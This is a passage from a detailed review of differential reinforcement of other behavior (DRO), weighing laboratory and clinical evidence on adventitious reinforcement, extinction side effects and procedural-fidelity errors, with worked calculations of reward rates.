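Ingvarsson and Fernandez use the same two articles to argue that adventitious reinforcement is rare. Rey and colleagues found some support for it, but the two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different conditions. Rey and colleagues drew theirs from what the students did under DRO. Ingvarsson and Fernandez were reviewing time-based schedules, and the figures they cite from the articles describe the variable-time comparison.

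In the experiments with longer exposure, three of nine participants temporarily made more alternative responses on the variable-time schedule, but the effect didn't recur when the same people were put on that schedule again. Over the whole variable-time condition, contingency strength for the alternative response (the measure from the classroom example) was −0.55, which means that rewards were less likely after that response than at other times. In the replication, contingency strength was positive for only four of nine participants, in one session each.

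The value of −0.55 is surprisingly low. A timer delivers rewards regardless of what anyone is doing, so over a long enough period the value should be close to zero, as it was for the girl's spitting. It can be strongly negative when the response is rare. If a student made only a few alternative responses and no reward happened to follow any of them, the first probability would be zero, and the result would be minus the proportion of the remaining periods that contained a reward. The figure is therefore good evidence that accidental pairings were scarce in those sessions, but we shouldn't read it as a fixed property of variable-time schedules.

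It tells us even less about DRO, which does not treat all responses alike. For example, a student's session might divide into 100 short slices. She clicks the target in 20 of them, clicks the other button in 20 and sits still in 60. She receives 20 rewards. Under DRO, none of the rewards can fall in a slice with a target click, and we can assume they spread evenly over the other 80 slices. If a timer delivers the rewards instead, they spread evenly over all 100.

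| What she is doing | Slices | Rewards under DRO | Contingency strength under DRO | Rewards on a timer | Contingency strength on a timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the target | 20 | 0 | −0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Clicking the other button | 20 | 5 | +0.06 | 4 | 0 |
| Sitting still | 60 | 15 | +0.13 | 12 | 0 |

For the other button under DRO, the calculation is 5/20 − 15/80, or about +0.06. Clicking it is no better than sitting still, since a quarter of the slices contain a reward in either case. The value is positive because the button is compared with everything else she does, including target clicks, which never coincide with a reward. A value measured on the timer therefore can't be used in place of one measured under DRO, even when the number of rewards is the same.

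The small advantage also disappears as DRO succeeds. Once the student has stopped clicking the target, a reward is as likely while she uses the other button as while she does anything else, so the contingency strength is zero. This may partly explain why alternative responding rose early in the longer experiments and then faded, although a student who was just trying things out would produce the same pattern. Comparing contingency strength for the alternative response with the number of responses, both early and late in DRO, would help distinguish these explanations.

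### Children with a rewarded and an unrewarded alternative

Hangen and colleagues worked with five children, some with intellectual and developmental disabilities and some with no known diagnosis. They measured a target response and two kinds of other behavior. They called a response with an established history of reinforcement *target-other* and all remaining other behavior *nontarget-other*. For the girl who hits her neighbors, drawing would be target-other if her teacher had often praised it, and humming would be nontarget-other if it had never been rewarded.

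For every child, other behavior increased, at least initially, in one or more DRO conditions. That result alone would appear to replicate the experiment by Jessel and colleagues. But Hangen and colleagues also put the children on extinction, and the two kinds of other behavior then changed in different ways. In three of the five children, the target and target-other responses dropped to low rates. Nontarget-other responding, however, was higher under extinction than under DRO.

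A reward can't have strengthened a response in a condition without rewards. Hangen and colleagues therefore suggest that the increases in both kinds of other behavior under DRO may have come from extinction-induced variability, since DRO also stops rewarding the target behavior.

This explanation fits the nontarget-other responses well. If anything, the DRO rewards seem to have held them down, perhaps because a child who is still earning something has less reason to try other responses. The explanation fits the target-other response less well. If variability alone had raised that response under DRO, it should have stayed high under extinction too, but it fell to a low rate in three children. The DRO rewards may have helped maintain it. That would fit adventitious reinforcement, and it would also fit induction, since a reward could prompt a child to return to a response that had earned rewards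 before. Hangen and colleagues compared DRO only with extinction. A yoked schedule would have shown whether the same rewards had this effect without the rule about the target.

Experiments with people also leave some doubt about how generally extinction makes behavior more variable, because people's sequences of responses have not always become more varied when the rewards stopped. In *Temporal Dynamics of Extinction-Induced Behavior*, Hagopian and Nall studied how the old response breaks down in people with intellectual and developmental disabilities when extinction begins without any signal. Their participants responded in bouts, and the response declined because the pauses between bouts grew longer. A child who followed that pattern would go back and forth early in extinction between the old behavior and whatever else she might do, with more and more time between returns to the old behavior.

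If spitting used to get the girl a reaction from adults, it resembles Hangen and colleagues' target-other response, and tokens might maintain it. If spitting has never got her anything, their results suggest it might appear when hitting stops working, and withdrawing the tokens could make it more frequent.

### People who receive rewards for nothing

Some older experiments tested how readily accidental pairings build a habit in people when there is no target response to suppress. In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 undergraduates in front of three large levers and did not ask them to do anything in particular. A counter added a point every 30 or 60 seconds, either at fixed intervals or on average. Each time, a red lamp lit and a buzzer sounded briefly. Three colored signals also came on, with no consistent relation to the points or to anything the students did.

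Three of the 20 students developed persistent superstitious behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that such conditioning, if it happened at all, is not very common. Ono's sample is too small to show how uncommon it is, because with three cases in 20, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. At the upper end, many children in a school would be affected. Ono's procedure was also not DRO, so the students never had to give up a previously reinforced response.

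The strongest case for accidental strengthening in people comes from a 1963 experiment by Catania and Cutts, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe. Participants had two buttons. Presses on the first produced reinforcers at intervals averaging 30 seconds, and presses on the second never produced any. Most people pressed both. They stopped pressing the second button when Catania and Cutts added a changeover delay, so that a press on the first button couldn't produce a reinforcer until some time after a switch from the second.

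The delay made a difference, which suggests that people had kept pressing the useless button because a reinforcer often came soon afterwards. If they had been pressing it merely for variety, the delay might have had little effect. But the delay also meant that switching back and forth between buttons postponed the next reinforcer. A resetting DRO penalizes its target behavior in the same way, and such a penalty could have stopped the useless presses whatever had been maintaining them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a different objection, that the change of schedule may itself have affected behavior.

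Adults in these experiments also think about what they are doing. Aeschleman and colleagues told some participants to keep the word "good" on a screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. The words came and went regardless of what they did. In one experiment the words appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, and in another every 15 seconds or never. People who were trying to prevent "bad" and saw it rarely or never were more confident than the other groups that they had found a way to control the word.

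Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that this finding concerns what people reported, not how they performed, and that adults may invent rules to explain coincidences. Similarly, any student in a DRO experiment who clicks a second button may be doing so because rewards have strengthened the response, or because she has formed a theory and is acting on it. Researchers can't tell which from the number of clicks, and a young child or a person with little language may not form such theories at all.

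Bloom and Esposito found that three-month-old infants vocalized about as much when an adult's attention came regardless of what they did as when it depended on their vocalizing. In a second experiment, a DRO that required five seconds without a vocalization produced the same rate as free attention. The attention itself seems to have set off the vocalizing, which would be a case of induction. Induction is less of a concern with points on a screen than with smiles and conversation, which many teachers use.

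### Harmless responses and harmful ones

The other responses in these experiments were harmless. The experimenters chose them because they were easy to count, and Hangen and colleagues deliberately rewarded one of theirs beforehand. The experiments show that a response the rule does not target can become more frequent during DRO, but not that DRO strengthens problem behavior such as spitting, screaming or tearing up worksheets. There are reasons to expect the effect on such behavior to be larger, and reasons to expect it to be smaller.

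A laboratory test of DRO with a harmless button would underestimate the risk that a new problem behavior will persist. Clicking a useless button is rewarded only when a click happens to coincide with a reward, but spitting can also make classmates laugh or bring an adult across the room. If a child starts to spit because hitting no longer works, these reactions may reward the spitting, which could then last long after a useless click would have faded.

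The narrow choice of responses has the opposite effect. With two buttons on the screen and little else to do, a student who isn't pressing the target button has a good chance of pressing the other one when a reward arrives. A child in a classroom can draw, talk, stare out of the window or hum, so chance rewards are spread over more behaviors. Any single unwanted behavior would usually be rewarded less often than the second button was.

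Miller's (1995) thesis on treatments for people with learning disabilities, *An experimental analysis of the momentary DRO schedule*, compared momentary DRO with whole-interval DRO. Unusually, she also recorded inappropriate behaviors that the DRO rule did not cover. Momentary DRO consistently gave people more reinforcers, yet Miller found some evidence that it reduced these untargeted behaviors more effectively. This result counts against a simple version of the warning, in which more rewards accidentally strengthen more unwanted behavior. But a comparison between two forms of DRO can't show how those behaviors would have changed without any rewards.

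Ingvarsson and Fernandez propose a sequence of tests for time-based schedules, and these tests would suit DRO equally well. Researchers would begin with an ethogram, the list of behaviors that zoologists draw up before observing an animal, and record every behavior on it instead of one or two chosen responses. If a behavior increased, they would deliver the same reward only when that behavior occurred, to test whether the reward could strengthen it. Finally, they would delay the reward whenever the behavior occurred, to see whether the behavior declined, as accidentally reinforced behavior should, or persisted, as pecking did in Williams and Williams's pigeons.

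## What clinical studies show about side effects

Clinicians use DRO with people who injure themselves or attack others, and some clinicians have reported that people cried, became aggressive or hurt themselves more during treatment. We can't treat these reports as evidence of adventitious reinforcement without knowing when the behavior occurred, because a reward can accidentally strengthen only behavior that it closely follows.

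### Distress over missed rewards

Cowdery, Iwata and Pace (1990), in *Effects and side effects of DRO as treatment for self-injurious behavior*, treated a nine-year-old boy who had scratched himself severely for a long time. They first tested what kept the scratching going and found that it did not depend on anything other people did. They concluded that it was probably *automatically reinforced*, meaning that scratching itself produced the sensation that maintained it. Ordinary extinction was not an option because adults could not withhold that sensation. They gave the boy tokens for not scratching, at first for every two minutes and later for longer periods. The treatment worked, but the boy showed emotional behavior when he failed to earn a token.

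Accidental reinforcement is an unlikely cause of the outbursts, because the boy became upset after missing a token, and a token would have to arrive during or just after an outburst to strengthen it. If every scratch restarts a two-minute interval, a one-minute outburst ends well before the next token can come. But if an outburst lasts more than two minutes without any scratching, a token will arrive during it, so DRO could prolong an outburst that a missed token had set off. A clinician could check for this by timing the outbursts. They should get longer or more frequent over the weeks if tokens are strengthening them, but rarer as the boy scratches less if they are only a reaction to missed tokens.

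In 1987 Lennox, Miltenberger and Donnelly reported aggression in people being treated for eating too fast. The therapists rewarded slower eating and interrupted bites that came too soon. Later writers cite the aggression as a side effect of DRO, but the treatment was not plain DRO, and interrupting a hungry person's bites may well provoke aggression under any reward schedule.

Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, raises a more general problem with such reports. He was replying to Balsam and Bondy, who had collected examples of reinforcement procedures that unexpectedly produced troublesome behavior, such as heavy drinking in rats that receive food at fixed intervals. Epstein asks whether the drinking is caused by the food or by the lack of food between deliveries. The same question applies to DRO, because a child on DRO receives rewards and also repeatedly fails to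 receive them.

### How much comes from extinction

Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues suggested in 1993 that side effects like the boy's distress may come from extinction. People and animals often become upset or aggressive when an expected reward fails to arrive, and DRO can cause this in two ways. When the girl hits, she no longer gets the attention she used to, and she also misses out on a token she might have earned. The boy who scratched missed out only on tokens, since scratching still produced its sensation, but that was apparently enough to upset him.

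If extinction causes the side effects, they should be worst in the first days, when the target response is still frequent and the learner misses many rewards. They should develop more slowly if the cause is accidental reinforcement.

*Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) examined 113 sets of data on extinction and found an *extinction burst*, an initial rise in the target response, in 24 percent of them. Bursts may have been less likely when clinicians combined extinction with another procedure. DRO combines extinction with rewards, which might make extinction easier to bear. However, the survey counted only increases in the target response, so it could have missed a child who started crying or throwing things but hit no more than before.

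Mazaleski and colleagues (1993) separately tested the two parts of DRO, rewarding the absence of a behavior and withholding the behavior's usual reward, with three women whose self-injury had been getting them attention. The self-injury changed little when the women earned rewards for refraining from it but could still get attention by hurting themselves. It fell when the researchers withheld the attention. If DRO worked mainly by strengthening other behavior, the rewards alone should have been enough to displace the self-injury.

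The boy who scratched improved without extinction, so the women's results do not hold for everyone. The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on what the DRO reward competes with. Tokens may have been worth more to the boy than the sensation of scratching, while the women could keep getting attention by hurting themselves and still collect some of the new rewards. A clinician who needs extinction to make DRO work also has to be ready for the side effects of extinction.

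Vollmer, Iwata and colleagues also compared DRO with noncontingent reinforcement (NCR), the clinical name for a time-based schedule. Under NCR, people whose self-injury had been maintained by attention at first received attention almost all the time. The therapists then reduced it in steps to 50 seconds in every minute, then 40, and eventually 20 seconds every five minutes. Both DRO and NCR reduced self-injury. Van Camp, Lerman and colleagues (2000), in *Variable-Time Reinforcement Schedules in the Treatment of Socially Maintained Problem Behavior*, cite this study as evidence that NCR delivers more reinforcement than DRO. They cite it and a later study as evidence that NCR also produces fewer bursts and a smaller increase in other inappropriate behavior.

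This result is hard to explain by accidental reinforcement. NCR gave people more attention and gave it unconditionally, so it had more opportunities to strengthen inappropriate behavior by accident. If those accidents were the main cause of side effects, NCR should have produced more of them. Extinction explains the difference better, since someone who receives attention for 50 seconds of every minute has little reason to be upset. But the two treatments differed in both the amount of attention and the rule for providing it, and only a yoked comparison would show how much each contributed to the difference.

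### Magazines and aggression

The clearest clinical case of apparent accidental reinforcement comes from NCR. *Negative side effects of noncontingent reinforcement* (Vollmer, Ringdahl and colleagues, 1997) describes the treatment of a person whose severe aggression had been getting them magazines. The researchers delivered magazines on a timer instead, but this produced an extinction burst and the aggression stayed high. According to Van Camp and colleagues, it often occurred in the 10 seconds before a magazine was due. Someone who hits and gets a magazine a few seconds later has no obvious way to know that it was coming anyway.

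The coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that a person is aggressive three times a minute, at random moments. The chance that a given 10-second period contains at least one aggressive act is

1 − e^(−3 × 10/60) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

About two in five magazines would then closely follow aggression even if the magazines had no effect on it. Comparing the 10 seconds before each delivery with 10-second periods at other times would show whether aggression is more common before deliveries. If it is, the person may be responding to the approach of the next magazine. If aggression is equally common at all times, the pairings may still be maintaining it, but their number alone is not enough to establish that.

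The therapists then added a momentary DRO, withholding a magazine if aggression was occurring when it was due, which reduced the aggression. This resembles the last test that Ingvarsson and Fernandez propose, because it prevents magazines from coinciding with aggression. Missing a magazine might also act as a punisher, so the result does not prove that the coincidence was the cause. It does show that a small change can make a time-based treatment work without a return to constant monitoring.

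The case is weaker evidence about other behavior under DRO because aggression was the target response, and magazines had reinforced it for some time before the treatment began. Food had similarly reinforced lever pressing in Davis and Bitterman's yoked rats. Accidental pairings may maintain a previously reinforced behavior but not establish a new one.

Van Camp and colleagues then tested whether the regularity of the timer matters. In experiments, animals often keep responding more on a fixed schedule than on a variable one, possibly because of accidental reinforcement. An animal that has earned food at regular intervals tends to respond faster as the next delivery approaches. If the food then comes at the same intervals whatever the animal does, many responses still occur just before a delivery. The animal can't time its responses this way on an irregular schedule.

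One study compared fixed and variable schedules with Roger, a 13-year-old who was aggressive when he wanted a dish scrubber, and Rachel, a 21-year-old who hit herself and other people to get her toys. Both schedules reduced the problem behavior. If accidental reinforcement were common in this treatment, the fixed schedule should have been less effective than the variable one.

Two people are too few to show that accidental reinforcement of other behavior is rare, and their treatment made such coincidences unlikely. Roger's first fixed interval was 14 seconds, his average time between losing the scrubber and becoming aggressive. The interval grew when he stayed calm and shrank when he didn't. Rachel began with her toys available for the whole session. In the animal experiments, however, free food came on the same schedule throughout, so a response that happened to precede it could keep doing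 so.

### Rewards that bring on the problem

In *A preliminary procedure for predicting the positive and negative effects of reinforcement-based procedures*, Piazza, Fisher and colleagues describe another way DRO can go wrong. Before starting DRO with two people who had severe self-injury and profound intellectual disability, they assessed which items each person preferred and how much self-injury occurred with each item. They then used different kinds of items as DRO rewards.

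| Item used as the reward | Self-injury under DRO |
|---|---|
| Preferred, and associated with high self-injury | Increased |
| Preferred, and associated with lower self-injury | Did not change |
| Not preferred, and associated with low self-injury | Did not change |

Induction, in which the reward itself sets off self-injury, explains the increase in self-injury better than accidental reinforcement does, because DRO withholds the reward after self-injury. If induction is the cause, changing the reward makes more sense than tightening the DRO rule.

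Piazza and colleagues showed that the preferred items associated with lower self-injury were reinforcers, but using these items in DRO did not reduce self-injury. An item can reinforce one response and still be too weak to compete with whatever maintains another.

### Evidence of benefit, and what researchers recorded

The side effects of DRO have to be weighed against its benefits, which are large for some problems. Mohamed, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of differential reinforcement of other behaviors therapy for tic disorder*, combined eight studies of 79 children who earned money for suppressing their tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds. Tics became less frequent in every study. The smallest proportional drop was from 4.4 tics a minute to 2.7, in a study of 21 children, and the largest was from 16.7 to 1.8, in a study of four.

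The standardized mean difference of −10.25 that Mohamed and colleagues report exaggerates the effect. It would mean that tics fell by about ten standard deviations. The largest change in any of the eight studies was between five and six standard deviations, in a study of three children, and the other seven were all below two. The figure makes sense if it is the raw difference between the averages, or about ten fewer tics a minute. That would still be a large improvement for a child who started with 17 a minute.

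None of the eight studies had a control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Most sessions lasted only five minutes, and Mohamed and colleagues conclude that DRO may help children manage tics temporarily. They also mention the fear that a child might earn a reward for suppressing tics while spitting or screaming, and they call for research on it. They could not have detected this problem in their own analysis, because they pooled only the number of tics per minute.

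Results are less impressive for automatically reinforced behavior in general, which is what the boy's scratching appeared to be. Gao's *Differential Reinforcement as Treatment for Problem Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* reviewed 15 studies published from 2015 to 2020 and found that differential reinforcement was effective by itself in two of them. The other 13 combined it with other components. Some researchers may have included these from the start, so the 13 studies don't necessarily show that differential reinforcement failed by itself. But when a treatment has several components, it is hard to tell which of them produced a benefit or a side effect.

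Behaviorist Book Club reproduces the abstract of a study in which DRO did not work for either of two people. Staff then added brief physical restraint or overcorrection, in which a person has to make amends for a behavior or repeatedly practice a better one. The target behaviors fell quickly. The researchers also tracked other behavior and found that the people spent more time on tasks or completed more work, but that self-stimulation increased. The increase in self-stimulation fits the warning about DRO, but staff had added a punishing procedure to the rewards, and either could have caused it.

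*Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* describes in unusual detail how five dogs with separation problems behaved when home alone before treatment. The researchers filmed the dogs and coded the videos using a list of 19 behaviors, from barking and scratching to yawning. On average, the dogs spent 23 percent of the time watching or sniffing their surroundings, 18 percent lying passively, 17 percent barking or whining and 15 percent chewing or scratching things. In treatment, the owners rewarded them by returning after the dogs had gone without problem behavior, at first for an instant and later for longer periods.

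The researchers did not repeat these time budgets during treatment, so the study can't show whether panting or pacing rose as barking fell. They recorded only whether and when problem behavior occurred and, for two dogs, when a chosen good behavior occurred. All five dogs stayed alone longer without the listed problems, which is a benefit, but the study did not test for side effects.

In one anecdote, a dog called Sadie often stayed quiet while her owner was away. The owner returned because Sadie was quiet, but Sadie then barked as the owner walked back in. She may simply have been excited, but the example shows how a reward that takes several seconds to deliver can follow the wrong behavior even when everyone applies the rule correctly.

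### Watching more than the target

The simplest safeguard is to count a few other behaviors before and after DRO begins. This doesn't prevent side effects, but it can reveal increases like the rise in self-stimulation seen in two people. Recording the time of each behavior and reward adds little work and can help identify the cause.

| Possible cause of a new problem | When it should occur | How it should change | What to try |
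|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | Often just before a reward | Builds up over repeated rewards | Withhold the reward while it is happening |
| Missed rewards or extinction | After a missed reward, or when the old reinforcer stops | Worst early on | Shorten the interval, or begin with free rewards |
| The reward itself | When the reward is present or expected | Lasts while that reward is in use | Change the reward |
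| Other people's reactions | When someone is likely to react | Lasts while people react | Change how they react |

These patterns are predictions from the different explanations, and real cases will often fit them less neatly. A reward that brings on a behavior can be hard to tell from one that reinforces it by accident, because in both cases the behavior may come just before delivery. Piazza and colleagues' assessment is one way to check for the first possibility in advance. Its evidence base is small, but watching what a child does with a toy before using it as a reward takes very little effort.

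### Adding behaviors to the rule

A teacher can also make the reward depend on the absence of several behaviors. The rule in the Italian prison program covered property damage as well as aggression, so nobody could earn a token by breaking furniture instead of hitting people. The dog researchers did something similar with Scarlet, who ran to a window and jumped up with her front feet on the sill. They would not let her owners return while she was doing this, even though they didn't classify it as problem behavior.

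A rule that covers more problem behaviors makes rewards harder to earn. Suppose a boy hits once every ten minutes on average and spits equally often, with both behaviors occurring at random and independently. His chance of going five minutes without hitting is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, but his chance of going five minutes without hitting or spitting is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Under the broader rule, he would miss many more rewards and might become more upset. Cutting the interval to two and a half minutes brings his chance of success back to about 61 percent. A teacher who adds a behavior to the rule should recalculate the interval from the average time between problem behaviors of any kind.

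Neither the prison study nor the dog study compared a broad rule with a narrow one, so the argument for this safeguard is mainly logical. The argument is strong for behaviors the teacher can foresee. She would still need to watch for new ones, because a rule can't exclude an unwanted behavior that nobody has thought of.

### Rewarding a chosen alternative

DRA avoids part of the problem by specifying what earns the reward. *A Comparison of Differential Reinforcement Procedures for Treating Automatically Reinforced Behavior* (Hedquist and Roscoe, 2019) compared DRA with DRO in three people with autism who engaged in stereotypy. No one blocked or interrupted the repetitive movements in either condition, so physical intervention did not confound the comparison. DRA did better on all three measures, with less stereotypy, more engagement in tasks and more tasks completed. Hedquist's earlier thesis,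 *Comparison of differential reinforcement procedures of treating automatically reinforced behavior*, reached the same conclusion with two participants. The two projects are closely related, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

DRA's advantage in completed tasks is expected, because DRA can reward work directly, while a person on DRO can earn every reward by sitting still. The difference in stereotypy agrees with the squirrel monkey experiment, in which DRO was generally the slower procedure. A task may keep someone's hands and attention busy, leaving less opportunity for repetitive movements. Hedquist and Roscoe did not measure new kinds of problem behavior, however, so their result supports DRA as a more effective treatment for these three people but does not show that it has fewer side effects.

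The dog study adds little clear support for DRA because the researchers chose which dogs to switch to it based on which were already relaxing. All five dogs began with DRO, and the researchers switched Harrison and Scarlet to DRA when they saw them lie down or sit. These two dogs succeeded on more than 94 percent of their trials, compared with 64 to 75 percent for the three that stayed on DRO. But Scarlet had reached an absence of two and a half minutes under DRO in her first session, before the switch. The researchers never required a longer absence in her later DRA sessions, although she did spend longer alone.

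The two procedures could be combined by giving the girl a token for each interval without hitting and an extra one for drawing. This would let her earn tokens easily in the early days, when she rarely draws, and give her a reason to draw more. However, she might earn so many tokens for not hitting that she sees no point in drawing to earn more.

Experiments that combined DRA with NCR suggest how serious that risk is. Van Camp and colleagues describe one in which people learned an alternative response even though they also got the same reinforcer for free. In another, by Goh, Iwata and DeLeon (2000), one person learned the alternative only when free reinforcers came less than once a minute, and a second person only when they came less than once every two minutes. DRO rewards are not entirely free, since the target response cancels them, but someone who has stopped the target response receives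 them almost as regularly. A teacher who combines DRO with DRA should therefore lengthen the DRO interval as hitting declines and keep rewarding drawing generously, so that drawing soon becomes the better way to earn tokens.

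## What happens when the unwanted behavior is missed or rewarded

A teacher can withhold a token only for a hit she notices. If she is helping another child when the girl hits a neighbor, the timer keeps running and the girl gets her token anyway. The teacher may also give in to a hit she meant to ignore, or forget to give a token the girl has earned. Each lapse has a different effect on what the girl gains by hitting.

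### Checking at one instant

In momentary DRO, the adult checks for the unwanted behavior only at the end of each interval, and so misses any that occurs earlier. The first results were discouraging. When Repp and colleagues tried to reduce classroom disruption in three students, two started on momentary DRO and kept disrupting until the researchers switched them to whole-interval DRO. The third improved on whole-interval DRO and stayed improved after a switch to momentary DRO. The researchers suggested that momentary DRO might maintain an improvement but not be strong enough to produce one. According to Miller, a 1986 experiment with nine people confirmed that momentary DRO could maintain an improvement.

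Miller argues that the original comparison was unfair to momentary DRO because the checks came exactly every five minutes and the researchers explained the rules to the students. Under momentary DRO, a student earned a treat if she was not being disruptive when the teacher raised her hand, while whole-interval DRO required her to behave for the full five minutes. A student who understood the momentary rule could disrupt for nearly five minutes, stop when the hand went up and still get the treat. Hammond and colleagues point out that most early research on regular checks included a signal at the end of the interval, so the poor results may have come from the signal rather than from checking only once.

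In 1993 Derwas and Jones compared momentary and whole-interval DRO without giving any instructions. Miller describes their five participants as having severe intellectual disabilities and no speech. Intervals lasted 15 to 30 seconds, depending on how often each person engaged in stereotypy. Momentary DRO reduced stereotypy more than whole-interval DRO for two people, about as much for two and less for one. The shorter intervals may have helped as much as the lack of instructions. In Miller's own six experiments on this question, momentary DRO was at least as effective as whole-interval DRO.

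Lindberg and colleagues made the checks irregular, a method called variable-momentary DRO. Their three participants injured themselves, and tests showed that this got them something from other people, such as attention. The method reduced self-injury in all three.

Irregular checks leave a student no safe time to be disruptive. Suppose she is disruptive for one minute in every five. If she knows that a check comes exactly every five minutes, she can disrupt between checks and still earn every treat. If a check is equally likely at any moment, she will fail about a fifth of them no matter when she disrupts, and she can be sure of earning every treat only by stopping.

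The penalty is much weaker for brief acts. The girl who hits once every 12 seconds might take a second over each hit, so a random check would catch her hitting about 8 percent of the time. Stopping altogether would raise her earnings by only 9 percent. Under a whole-interval resetting DRO, she has much more to gain. If hits come at random, at an average of λ per second, and the interval is T seconds, the average time between tokens is

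(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

With λ = 1/12 and T = 10, she earns a token every 15.6 seconds on average, or about 3.8 a minute. If she stopped hitting, she would earn six a minute, 56 percent more.

This may help explain why momentary checks have worked well for stereotypy, which can go on for much of the day. It also suggests that the checks alone may not have reduced self-injury, since extinction may account for much of the improvement if the treatment included it.

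Miller had people carry out either whole-interval or momentary DRO while watching a video. Those using whole-interval DRO gave rewards more accurately and rated it about as easy, even though the usual argument for momentary DRO is that staff find whole-interval DRO hard to run. Miller cites a 1979 whole-interval program that its researchers had to abandon because the staff struggled with it. Adding a second task, which is closer to a teacher's situation, seemed to disrupt whole-interval DRO more. No participant tried both procedures, so Miller treats the ratings as provisional.

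### Errors that reward the response

*Procedural fidelity* is the degree to which people carry out a procedure as designed. In DRO, a commission error is giving a reinforcer that should be withheld under the rule, and an omission error is failing to give one that was earned. In the experiments so far, researchers have introduced commission errors by giving points for clicks.

O'Neill and colleagues know of no study recording which errors people commonly make with DRO in practice. The percentages in the following experiments are therefore test values, not estimates of what happens in classrooms.

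Foreman and colleagues published the earliest of the three experiments in 2023. Students clicked a single button, which at first earned a point at most once every three seconds. The program then switched to a three-second DRO and alternated, minute by minute, between correct DRO and DRO with commission errors. At 80 percent fidelity, a fifth of clicks earned a point, and at 20 percent fidelity, four fifths did. Three of the six students still clicked rarely even at 20 percent fidelity. For the other three, DRO stopped working at 60 percent or below. Because correct DRO returned every other minute, the students were often reminded that not clicking earned points, so longer stretches of faulty DRO might have done more harm.

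In *A human-operant evaluation of commission and omission errors during differential reinforcement*, Hronek and Kestner (2025) used longer phases and tested the two kinds of error in different people. Commission errors at 80 or 60 percent fidelity made DRO less effective for 8 of 12 participants, and omission errors did so for 2 of 6. Some people clicked more under commission errors than they had in baseline, before DRO began. Hronek's dissertation on two of the experiments, *Evaluation of Commission and Omission Errors*, reports that clicking under omission errors stayed below baseline even when it increased.

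The way points accumulated can explain this difference. In baseline, a click could earn a point only once every three seconds, so nobody could earn more than 20 points a minute, however fast they clicked. With commission errors, every click had its own chance of earning a point. At 60 percent fidelity, someone who clicked 60 times a minute would earn about 24 points from the clicks alone, and someone who clicked faster would earn more. Omission errors gave people less reason to wait, but no direct reason to click, because a click never earned a point.

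The order of the phases also mattered. People who began with correct DRO and went down through 80 to 60 percent had fewer increases in clicking than people who began at 60 percent and worked up. A sudden drop from 100 to 60 percent was worse than a gradual one. A commission error can happen only when someone clicks, so a person who has already stopped has few chances to discover that clicking can now be rewarded.

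### What the errors paid

O'Neill and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in their August 2026 experiment, which used a two-second DRO. They analyzed data from 11 people, nine undergraduates and two members of the community. At 80 percent fidelity, a click had a one-in-five chance of earning a point, and two seconds without a click had a four-in-five chance. At 20 percent fidelity, those chances were reversed. Every click restarted the two seconds, even if it earned a point.

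The median reduction in clicking from baseline was 93.5 percent under correct DRO, 91.5 percent at 80 percent fidelity and 94 percent at 60 percent. It was 54.5 percent at 40 percent fidelity and only 5.5 percent at 20 percent. Results varied widely between people. Four of the 11 nearly stopped clicking in almost every phase. Another four clicked less only when fidelity was at least 60 percent, and the remaining three only when it was at least 80 percent.

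O'Neill and colleagues do not calculate what the volunteers could earn in each phase, but their schedules supply the numbers. Let f be the fidelity, written as a fraction. A minute contains 30 two-second intervals, so someone who never clicks earns 30f points a minute on average. Someone who clicks r times a minute, with every gap shorter than two seconds, never completes an interval but earns r(1 − f) points from the clicks. Clicking pays better when

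r > 30f / (1 − f)

The table compares waiting with clicking once a second.

| Fidelity | Points a minute for waiting | Points a minute for 60 clicks | Clicking pays better above | Median change in clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | never | −93.5% |
| 80% | 24 | 12 | 120 clicks a minute | −91.5% |
| 60% | 18 | 24 | 45 clicks a minute | −94% |
| 40% | 12 | 36 | any rate with gaps under two seconds | −54.5% |
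| 20% | 6 | 48 | any rate with gaps under two seconds | −5.5% |

The payoffs predict the results well at both ends of the table. At 80 percent fidelity, a volunteer would have had to click more than twice a second to earn more than by waiting. That was hardly possible, because the button vanished for about a third of a second after each click and reappeared somewhere else. At 20 percent fidelity, clicking once a second earned eight times as much as waiting. It also earned more than three times the baseline maximum of 15 points a minute, which could be why a few people clicked faster than they had during baseline.

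The difference in points between clicking and waiting predicts behavior less well at intermediate levels of fidelity. At 60 percent fidelity, clicking once a second earned a third more points than waiting, yet clicking fell in both phases for eight of the ten people who completed them. At 40 percent, clicking earned three times as many points as waiting, and it still fell in both phases for four of nine people. These people earned fewer points than they could have, even though the highest scores won prizes.

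The most likely reason is that the volunteers never found out about the change. One volunteer clicked once in her first 40 percent phase and got no point for it, so to her this looked like ordinary DRO with fewer points. The program gave no signal that anything had changed, and because correct DRO came first in every session, she had already learned that waiting earned points. DRO at 60 percent fidelity may therefore work only as long as people don't test it.

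A volunteer could also combine waiting and clicking by waiting two seconds, then clicking right away and starting again. At 80 percent fidelity, each round would earn an average of 0.8 points for the wait and 0.2 for the click. If a round took 2.3 seconds, she would earn about 26 points a minute, slightly more than the 24 for never clicking. The graphs would show about 26 clicks a minute, which could look like a partly successful treatment.

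O'Neill and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as tentative, partly because the phases were short. The errors also occurred by chance, so the fidelity a person experienced could be far from the planned level. A software fault cut the experiment short for two volunteers. Real problem behavior often has a longer history of reinforcement and takes more effort than the mouse clicks in the experiment, and DRO intervals in treatment are usually longer.

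Only the condition with 20 percent fidelity differed significantly from correct DRO. The test found no significant difference at 60 percent fidelity, but with only 11 people, that is weak evidence that there was none. Clicking fell by at least 80 percent in 17 of 22 phases at 80 percent fidelity, but in only 14 of 22 phases of correct DRO. This is probably because correct DRO came first and the averages included the time when people were still working out the task, not because errors improved the treatment. One volunteer, for example, kept clicking at her baseline rate for the first three minutes.

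### Which error does more harm

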